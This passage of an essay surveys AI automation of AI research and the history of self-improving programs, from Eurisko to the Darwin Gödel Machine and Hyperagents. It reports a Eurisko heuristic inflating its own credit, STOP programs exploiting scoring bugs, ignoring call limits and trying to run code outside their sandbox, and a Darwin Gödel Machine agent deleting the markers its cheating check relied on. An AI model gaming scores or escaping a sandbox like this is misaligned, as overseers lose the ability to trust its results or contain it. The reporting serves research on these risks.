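We know from this who wrote the code, but not who decided that the company needed it. Much of the code also has nothing to do with making Claude more intelligent. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer in the service that customers' programs use to access Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

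In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded from the figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He said this was his own opinion and that some of his colleagues disagree.

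A simple economic model shows why the answer could be so much lower than eight. Suppose research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, so that it is proportional to the square root of each. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If code has a weight of only one third, the multiplier is the cube root of 8, which is 2. If Claude also writes longer programs than people do for the same purpose, the true multiplier is lower still.

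Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company thought the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

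Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to try to measure AI's share of the whole job of making its models. The company divided that work into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each task AI did each month, using records such as messages between staff. The ratings use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels that matter most. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

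By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but it did nothing at AL5. According to monthly figures collected by Globaia, a publisher of charts about AI and other global trends, the share Claude led was 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June and 22% in July.

In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code but led only 12% of the work. Both figures can be accurate because an engineer can plan a program, have Claude write all of it, and then correct the result. The 12% is a better indicator of how close Anthropic is to a model that builds its successor.

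The index also has weaknesses. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to rate AI's work. The AI's ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time, but one level is the entire difference between "collaborates" and "leads". Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so people do not have a firm idea of where the boundary is. The rise from 1% to 26% is probably too large to be explained by loose ratings, but I would not rely on the exact figures.

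OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's. These figures measure how long the agents ran, which may have little to do with how much they achieved.

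OpenAI reports that over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. So the "human direction" in the definition includes a good deal of help. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Researchers each ran more experiments than ever, but OpenAI cautions that it also had much more compute than in 2025.

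### Has the pace of progress changed?

A company could automate much of its work without getting better models any sooner. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain its staff get from AI. Staff reported a fourfold gain, so that would mean a fortyfold one. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions this estimate. Its guess is that making researchers about five times faster would be enough. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reported no sustained doubling of the pace.

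Anthropic had by then promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Shirin Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that their access would be comparable to that of its own employees. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and looked at test scores for unreleased models. METR concluded on 5 November, according to Globaia's summary, that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

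The estimate is based partly on a version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR got a higher figure than the one in Anthropic's latest system card, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. When METR added other companies' models, the speed-up fell to a factor of 1.4. That could be more accurate if Anthropic was only catching up with its rivals.

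METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Based on that guess, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about seven months. The November estimate fits Redwood's guess better than Anthropic's, unless the help staff get from AI grew severalfold after the spring.

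These findings cover one company and tasks with clear measures of success. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. It is not yet clear from the figures whether the speed-up was a single jump or will lead to further speed-ups.

### Giving an agent the whole project

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures mostly describe work in which a person chose the problem. Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when an agent gets only the research question. They used the questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model for tables of data is facing data unlike what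 it has seen before.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

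The agents' judgment was much worse. Both started with reasonable ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personalities planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Neither agent spent half its budget for the model. The researchers found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results, and both agents gave up more appealing claims.

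Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own way of answering the question. The standard was also high, since most human researchers don't get into NeurIPS either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and nearly all the same failures recurred. A poor scaffold is therefore less likely to have caused them, although two scaffolds are not many.

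Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind. If most of it is improving results on a known measure, the agents' weakness matters less than the two rejections suggest.

### Where the laboratories stand on Yudkowsky's scale

Yudkowsky's 2002 scale describes how much of an AI's improvement comes from the AI itself rather than its programmers. At the second step, the AI barely speeds up the project. At the third, it does a significant part of the work, but its programmers supply nearly all the creativity. At the fourth, it makes the same kind of improvements as they do.

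Anthropic seems to be at the third step. A year's progress in seven months is too large a speed-up for the second, and even METR's low figure of 1.3 would be hard to call negligible. Nobody has tested how much the company would slow down without Claude, but METR has tried to answer the same question by estimating AI's contribution. The company probably reached the third step during 2026, since Claude led only about 1% of the work in March.

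The case for the fourth step relies on signs that Claude is starting to have ideas of its own. In the study on weak supervisors, the agents designed every experiment and beat the human researchers. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. The best model in November 2025, five months earlier, scored 51%.

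These two cases are weaker evidence than they sound. In the first, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. In the second, Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. In Epoch AI's map of the work at frontier laboratories, which Globaia reproduces, people still choose what to work on, divide up the compute and decide what to release.

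OpenAI is probably at the third step too, but the evidence is weaker because no outsider has published a comparable estimate of its pace. OpenAI's own figures show that agents do a great deal of supervised work but very little planning.

Yudkowsky's scale applies to both companies because it compares the AI's contribution to the project with its programmers', and these projects produce a successor. Someone could object that neither company belongs on the scale, since he meant it for an AI improving itself and Claude mostly writes software for a company that will later train a different model. Counting only the parts of itself that an AI rewrites, such as its scaffold, might put both companies back at the second step. The change since 2002 is that the company has to train the successor before anyone benefits from the AI's work.

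The fourth step would be easier to recognise now than in 2002, when Yudkowsky had no test for whether an AI's ideas were of the same kind as its programmers'. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. If the original authors started marking the agents' papers as highly as a decent colleague's second-best work, that would be a good reason to move the laboratories up to the fourth step.

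## Which programs have rewritten themselves, and how far did they get?

Several programs have rewritten parts of themselves since about 1980. Each either ran out of improvements or stopped at a limit its makers had set. The recent ones have published scores, but a program can score higher on a task without getting better at improving itself, and a seed AI would have to do both.

### Eurisko

Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 as the successor to AM, his program for making discoveries in mathematics. AM began with simple ideas about sets and a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, which guided it towards promising topics and helped it judge how interesting the results were. It reached numbers and primes, then slowed down. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* attributes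 the slowdown to AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the subjects it had reached.

The obvious cure was to add heuristics as one more subject for AM to explore. This was much harder than Lenat had expected, and he explained why in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the new program. AM made its discoveries by altering short pieces of Lisp code, for example by removing an input or replacing one function with another. Feeding the same number twice to a routine that adds two numbers turns it into doubling, and the same change turns multiplication into squaring. Lisp is so close to mathematics that many of these small changes produced a worthwhile idea. When Lenat tried them on heuristics, which were also written in Lisp, he almost always got rules that were useless or worse.

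For Eurisko, Lenat designed a language that spreads each heuristic over dozens of slots. One slot might hold a quick test of whether the rule could be relevant, another a slower, more careful test, and another a number rating the rule's worth. A small change to one slot usually gave a rule that still made sense. For example, one rule was to try splitting a list of tasks into about three if it had grown to more than four times the average length. Replacing "four" with "six" gave another sensible rule, which the program could try out. Heuristics could make such changes to other heuristics and even to themselves.

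Lenat also stored the program's main loop this way. The loop picked a topic, then a task within it, then the rules that might help, and afterwards reviewed what had happened. He wanted Eurisko to rewrite this loop, but he reports that its attempts always caused bugs because it contained too little knowledge about programming and how learning works. So Eurisko could alter its rules of thumb but failed at the deeper changes that Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI requires.

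Eurisko's most famous success was in a contest for the war game *Traveller*, in which players spent an imaginary trillion credits on fleets of space warships and fought each other. Lenat gave Eurisko the rules, and it designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and adjusted both the designs and its heuristics about design. Most human players built a modest number of large ships. Eurisko chose 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and Lenat won the 1981 US championship with them. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with another strange fleet. He then retired from the contest because the organisers had told him they would stop holding it if he kept winning.

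Eurisko had a lot of help from Lenat, who went through its results after about every twelve hours of running time, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Turing had expected a human experimenter to judge each new child machine, and Lenat was still doing much of that job.

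Lenat had to watch for heuristics that raised their own worth without contributing anything. A heuristic's worth went up when it contributed to a valuable discovery, and one new heuristic rose almost to the maximum very quickly. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic discovered something good. Eurisko could rewrite any safeguard it could reach, so he had to put a small part of the program permanently out of its reach.

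Eurisko stopped producing useful ideas for much the same reason as AM. Making small changes and keeping the good ones works only while the language used to express ideas suits the subject. As a program moves into new areas, its language fits less well, so useful ideas need longer and more intricate code, which a small change is more likely to ruin. Eurisko could delay the problem by inventing new slots, but someone, mostly Lenat, still had to supply a suitable language for each new subject. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, because he had decided that programs like Eurisko had too little knowledge of the world to keep learning.

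In *Discovery Systems* (1987), a paper from MIT's AI laboratory, Haase recalled that Lenat's program AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but no automated super-mathematicians had followed. He also thought Lenat was unusual for trying to explain and fix what had gone wrong, because most AI projects were abandoned after a handful of examples.

### A language model as the editor

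Eurisko had trouble finding sensible changes. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of code and, when asked to improve a program, often suggests something reasonable. Researchers could therefore try Eurisko's loop again with a much better source of ideas.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, did this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wrote a short scaffold called an improver. It takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also a program, so the researchers could ask it to improve itself. If *I*₀ is the original, then

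*I*₁ = *I*₀(*I*₀), *I*₂ = *I*₁(*I*₁), and so on.

They scored an improver by how good other programs were after it had worked on them. GPT-4 never changed, and neither did the scoring.

The task was to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings. A hidden rule labels each string by whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones, but some of the labels given to the program are wrong. The original improver scored about 61%, and the average score rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 suggested several well-known search methods, such as keeping a list of the best attempts and building on those.

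Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the more successful improvers, after four rounds, on five new tasks. It beat the original on all of them. On a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT, the programs it produced scored 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for those from the original improver. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. This is evidence that the later version was better at improving programs. But they point out that an improver that is better at improving other programs need not be better at improving itself, and their score did not directly measure how well it improved itself.

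With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the improvers got worse on average, and only 12% of runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often had sensible ideas but implemented them badly, and some changes that did little harm to a short program damaged the improver. This fits Yudkowsky's warning about unintelligent cores rather well, since the same loop produced better or worse improvers depending on the model it used.

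Some of the programs the loop produced exploited mistakes in the scoring. One returned its predictions in an unexpected layout, which made the scoring code miscount correct answers and report an accuracy of over 1,000%. When the researchers did not strictly enforce the limit on calls to GPT-4, programs that ignored it did better, so the improver kept them. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 new versions of the improver, and 0.42% of them tried to run code outside the sandbox, the sealed-off area meant to contain it. Comments in the code usually gave efficiency as the reason. Adding a warning did not reduce the figure.

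Zelikman and colleagues say this is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same. The model also stays the same in the later systems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. A coding agent edits its own scaffold, and the researchers then count how many programming problems the new version can solve.

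The first agent was deliberately simple. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Another model, OpenAI's o1, read the records of the parent's failures and wrote a request for one improvement. The parent then made that change to its own code. If the child could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it was worse than its parent.

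The system picks parents at random, with probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of problems the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the problems and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children the weight falls to 0.1. An agent that solves 20% and has no children gets about 0.05, so the system will occasionally try it anyway. This helped, because the ancestors of the best agent included two that were worse than their own parents.

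The agents could not change Claude, the method of picking parents, the tests, or the step in which o1 wrote the requests. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but they left this for later because it would take too much computing power.

After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20% to 50% on a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in public software, and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes were ones a good programmer might make. The new code let the agents view part of a file and replace one exact piece of text, try again if a solution was empty or changed only the tests, and produce several solutions and have a model choose between them.

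These gains need some discounting. The 38% comes from 50 exercises that the system had also used to choose its best agent. On the full Polyglot set, that agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The best publicly available agent designed by people, running on the same Claude model, solved 51% of the same SWE-bench sample. So the system had roughly caught up with human engineers, but both results may be close to the most that a better scaffold could get out of that model.

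The improvements also transferred unevenly. Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, and it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% with the same model in the original scaffold. But on Polyglot, switching the best agent from the model it had evolved with to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 33.3%, compared with 32% in the original scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave much the same result. The system had evidently learned, in part, to work around the weaknesses of one particular model.

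A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. (The same number of problems cost $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot, so the price depends heavily on the test.)

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used a tool when they hadn't. They detected false claims by checking for markers that the scaffold wrote whenever an agent used a tool. After only two changes, one agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote them, despite instructions not to touch the markers. When the researchers hid the checking code from the agents, this cheating became less common but didn't stop. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic had cheated in much the same way more than forty years earlier.

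The o1 model could also see SWE-bench's private tests when it wrote its requests, so it could easily have included the answers. The researchers read the changes and found no sign that it had.

### Do later versions make better improvements?

Zhang and colleagues tried to answer this by running the system again, but they kept the first agent fixed and had it make every modification. The agents it modified could get better at coding, but none of them used that skill to write the next version.

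| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Cost of a SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% | |
| Full system | 50% | 38% | $22,000 |
| Frozen improver | 39% | 28% | $10,000 |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23% | 14% | $10,000 |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% | |

The frozen improver made most of its progress early and then slowed down. The full system went further, so the later agents seem to have been better at making changes. They also broke their own code less often. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the improver was frozen.

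These scores give a crude estimate of *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. On SWE-bench, self-improvement raised the total gain from 19 points to 30, a factor of about 1.6. Setting 1/(1 − *k*) equal to that factor gives a *k* of a little under 0.4, and the Polyglot scores give about the same figure. Percentage points are a poor unit, since the last few problems are harder than the first few, and a run of 80 rounds can't show what would happen after 800. But the estimate is well below 1, as one would expect of a system that seems to be catching up with human scaffold designers rather than passing them.

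The comparison was also not quite fair, because the full system cost more than twice as much as the frozen one for the same number of rounds. Spending another $12,000 on the frozen improver could show how much of the gap it would close. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full Polyglot run three times and got similar results, but they do not report repeating the more expensive SWE-bench run.

Coding is a special case, because an agent changes its own scaffold by writing code. There is no reason to think that an agent that gets better at reviewing scientific papers will also get better at rewriting its own code. To address this, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) merged the part that does the task and the part that makes the improvements into one program, which can edit all of itself. This removed the fixed step in which o1 wrote requests, but the language model, the tests and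 the method of choosing parents stayed the same in the main experiments.

The new system did about as well on coding as the old one, reaching 26.7% on the full Polyglot set, although nobody had tailored it to coding. It also learned to predict whether conferences would accept research papers, and got 71% right on papers it had not seen, compared with 63% for an existing hand-built reviewer. A version of the original Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted by hand for these tasks got 59%, but with five runs of each, the gap between it and the new system was not statistically significant. The new system also designed reward functions for training a simulated robot, and these worked slightly better than rewarding the robot directly for what the test measured.

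The researchers then ran the most direct test so far of whether a program has improved its ability to improve. They took improvers from finished runs on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, marking solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each improver had 50 rounds to produce a better marker but could no longer change itself. The researchers called the gain in the marker's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, "improvement@50".

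| Improver | Marker it began with | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The original | The original | 0.0 |
| From the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine | From the same run | 0.0 |
| From the new system | From the same run | 0.63 |
| From the new system | The original | 0.62 |
| The original | From the new system | 0.10 |

So the new system's improvers had learned something general about making improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had got much better at their own tasks but had learned nothing they could use on this one. The new system's improvers had given themselves a memory and a way to track scores. One, for example, recorded that its 55th generation was accurate but too harsh and its 64th was better balanced, along with a plan to combine the two. A few rounds later it recorded that a correction had gone too far.

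The gain of 0.63 probably makes the improvers look better than they are. The original marker scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so its score doesn't measure how well the language model could mark mathematics. An improver that had learned to check the format first would gain a lot immediately. When the researchers started from a good hand-built marker instead, 200 rounds raised its score from 0.67 to 0.70 on the test problems and from 0.561 to 0.601 on a larger set.

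The advantage also seems to fade. Zhang and colleagues let the system go on changing itself for 200 rounds on the mathematics task. It reached 0.64 when it started with the experienced agents and 0.61 when it started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier self-improvement gave it a head start but no clear lasting advantage. The researchers say they have not shown self-improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

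Other groups have changed different parts of the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, covers *Gödel Agent*, *Live-SWE-Agent* and the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. Gödel Agent changes its own code while running. Live-SWE-Agent adds to its tools while fixing a bug, so it does not need a long run beforehand. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. This is closer to what a seed AI would need, because an agent with a mediocre score may still be the ancestor of very good ones.

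### Improving the code that trains a model

These systems all keep the language model they started with. To get a better model, an AI would have to change the training process, and two projects have let AI edit part of it.

Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described *AlphaEvolve* in 2025. A person gives the system a program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies code that scores the results automatically. Google's Gemini models generate changes, and the system keeps a varied collection of good versions to build on. AlphaEvolve can also evolve some of the instructions it gives to Gemini, but it does not rewrite its own program or Gemini's weights.

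AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, took 49. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by improving one calculation that Google uses constantly in the process. The chips have to split large multiplications into smaller pieces, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them. This made the calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The calculation must therefore have taken up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

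Gemini had therefore helped to speed up the training of later Gemini models. The DeepMind team described the gains as moderate and said they would take months to lead to a better AlphaEvolve. A 1% saving allows about 1% more training, which would hardly make the next model better at finding improvements. AlphaEvolve also needs a reliable automatic score, so it is much better suited to making a known calculation faster than to judging a new idea about how a model should learn.

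In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanoGPT, released autoresearch, which lets a coding agent experiment on the program that trains a small language model. According to the technology blog techntrek (2026), the agent may edit only one file, containing the model's design and the training procedure. It cannot change the data or the test, or install new software. A person writes the agent's instructions in ordinary language and leaves it to work.

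Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, so the agent can run about a hundred a night. Garry's List, another site that covered the release, praised this fixed limit for making the comparison between changes fair. The agent then measures how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits. Unlike loss per token, this measure stays comparable when the agent changes how the model divides text into tokens.

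Karpathy left his agent running for two days, and Fortune (2026) reported that it did 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. When he applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained 11% faster.

About one experiment in 35 was useful. A person might have had a better success rate but would not have run 700 experiments in a weekend. Scores vary a little from run to run, so some of the 20 changes may only have been lucky, but the larger model was a good check on whether they worked together. The five-minute limit also favours changes that help a model learn quickly at the start, so a change that helps only after weeks of training would look like a failure.

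Autoresearch edits training code, but it does not improve itself. The agent that runs the experiments is a large commercial model, and the model it improves is far too small to replace it.

### How far up Yudkowsky's scale?

Yudkowsky's 2002 scale for the continuity of self-improvement has four steps, from sparse to continuous to recursive self-improvement. A program at the first step uses up its fixed routines and stops. At the second, it finds a few more improvements if it gets far more computing power. At the third, it always has something left to try. At the fourth, its own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement.

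Eurisko was near the sparse end, at the second step. Running it longer produced more discoveries for a while, but it depended on Lenat for new kinds of improvement. It arguably did better at times, since it invented a few useful heuristics that made other discoveries possible. The Self-Taught Optimizer also belongs at the second step, because most of its gains came in the first few rounds.

The Darwin Gödel Machine might be at the third step, because it was still finding improvements after a frozen improver had slowed down. But the researchers stopped it after 80 rounds and do not know whether it would have kept going, so the second step is the safer choice. Its successor is harder to place. On the mathematics task, the original improver got nowhere in 50 rounds, while an improver that had changed itself made a great deal of progress, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by the fourth step.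 However, the later runs levelled off as though the system were still at the second step. Yudkowsky seems to have assumed that a program would learn to find improvements continuously before its own changes opened up new ones, and this system may have done these things in the opposite order.

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch seem to be at the second step, since both find more when they have more computing power but don't get better at searching as a result. Strictly speaking, they may not belong on the scale, because they improve other programs.

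Researchers could fairly easily test whether any of these systems is really recursive. They could take the improver from every tenth generation of a long run and give each one the same unfamiliar task, starting from a marker or a coding agent that already works. If later improvers kept producing larger gains, the system would be improving its ability to improve. *Hyperagents* compared the original improver with only one other from each run, chosen because its descendants had gained so much.

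## Does AI improve through insight or through scale?

Yudkowsky expected the winning AI project to be the one that understood something the others did not. Robin Hanson thought technology almost never works that way, and the two argued about it at length in November and December 2008. They debated again, in person, in June 2011, and each has returned to the subject since. Neither foresaw how companies would build AI, but what has happened since is relevant to both their arguments.

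### Engelbart's head start

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help to make better tools. It plans to keep its best inventions to itself and repeat this loop until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor. Loops like this are common, he wrote, but they usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

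His real example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, decades before most people had any of them. But the tools had not made his team radically more productive, even at making tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

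Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some key idea, and doubted that seeing modern software would have helped him much. Good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. If a closed loop of improving tools failed under such good conditions, Hanson asked, why should anyone expect more from a small team with an AI?

*Engelbart and future of nanotechnology* (2008), a reader's blog post, summarises Yudkowsky's reply that most thinking happens in processes people cannot observe in themselves, and that a mouse or a better screen affects only the small part they can. Engelbart had also pictured everyone using a computer as well as he did. In Yudkowsky's terms, the loop was only weakly self-improving because it left Engelbart's brain unchanged. This explains the failure, but it also means that no human team could have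 been a fair test of the idea.

Hanson then listed what determines how far the best competitor in an industry is ahead of the second best. The gap tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once helps a company win again. It tends to be small when competitors share standards, buy from one another or can find out what the others are doing. He thought the first living things had wiped out every rival form of life, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results because knowledge had become harder to keep secret.

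Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next effort. He thought this explained much of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the term and saw no reason for AIs to have more of this advantage than human teams with good tools.

### Architecture or content

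Yudkowsky's best evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, but chimpanzees have nothing close to a third of our technology. Evolution had only a few million years to make the changes, so there cannot have been many. Yudkowsky inferred that a few changes to a mind's design can have a disproportionately large effect. A project that found the equivalent changes for AI might gain a large lead over everyone else. He also doubted that its rivals could catch up by trading knowledge, since an AI might store what it knows in a form that an AI of a different design could not use.

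Hanson thought the important human advantage was the ability to pass on what others have learned. A person who grows up among others inherits thousands of years of discoveries, far more than anyone growing up alone could invent. On this view, a mind is capable mainly because it knows a lot, and a better design helps much less than more knowledge. He defended Lenat's Cyc project and drew the same lesson from Eurisko as Lenat had. He also expected AI to settle on shared standards, as other technologies have, because systems that could exchange knowledge would beat those that could not.

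Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained very little knowledge. A programmer can link a symbol named "bird" to a symbol named "flies", but the program understands no more about birds than if the symbols were random letters, and adding a million more symbols would not help.

By 2011 Hanson had narrowed the disagreement to how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If there are a few enormous ones, a single project could find one and leap ahead, but if there are thousands of small ones, no project will find them all and projects will borrow from one another.

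In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, without seeing any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple design had surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge without using it. Hanson pointed out that Go is one game with exact rules, and that mastering it shows little about how many insights a general mind needs.

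AlphaGo Zero also needed an enormous amount of compute. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training it took about 300,000 times as much as training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that revived interest in neural networks in 2012. A team with the same idea in 2012 would not have had enough compute to carry it out.

### Four times as much compute every year

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it grows more than a million-fold in ten years. Moore's law, the steady improvement of ordinary chips, would give about a 32-fold increase over the same period. Companies got the rest by designing chips for AI, buying far more of them and running them for longer.

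Yudkowsky has since conceded that neural networks scaled up and became general much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. Cyc, the project Hanson favoured, also turned out to be a poor guide to how AI would develop. Its staff typed in facts for decades, while language models picked up a vast amount of common sense by reading. Both men can still claim to have been partly right, because the models use a general method of learning, as Yudkowsky expected, and owe most of their usefulness to an immense stock of human knowledge, as Hanson expected.

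The growth in compute does not settle their argument, though, because software was improving at the same time. If software made most of the difference, it would still be unclear whether the improvement came from a few big ideas or many small ones.

### How fast software has improved

Researchers measure software progress by how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a company needs 100 units of compute to train a model this year and only 25 to train an equally good one next year, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold.

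*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) popularized the idea of measuring algorithmic progress by how much less compute is needed to match an earlier result. It found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. The standard study of this progress in language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell to about a third each year.

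The newer estimates are higher and vary a lot. One difficulty is that tests wear out: within a few years every new model gets nearly full marks, and the test can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows the formula

score = *σ*( *α*(*C* − *D*) )

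where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test and *α* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks. The researchers then looked for the values that best fitted 1,324 known scores, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

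The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year according to the main method, and by a factor of twenty according to a second statistical method. Comparing models directly gives a factor of about ten, but individual comparisons range from two to four hundred.

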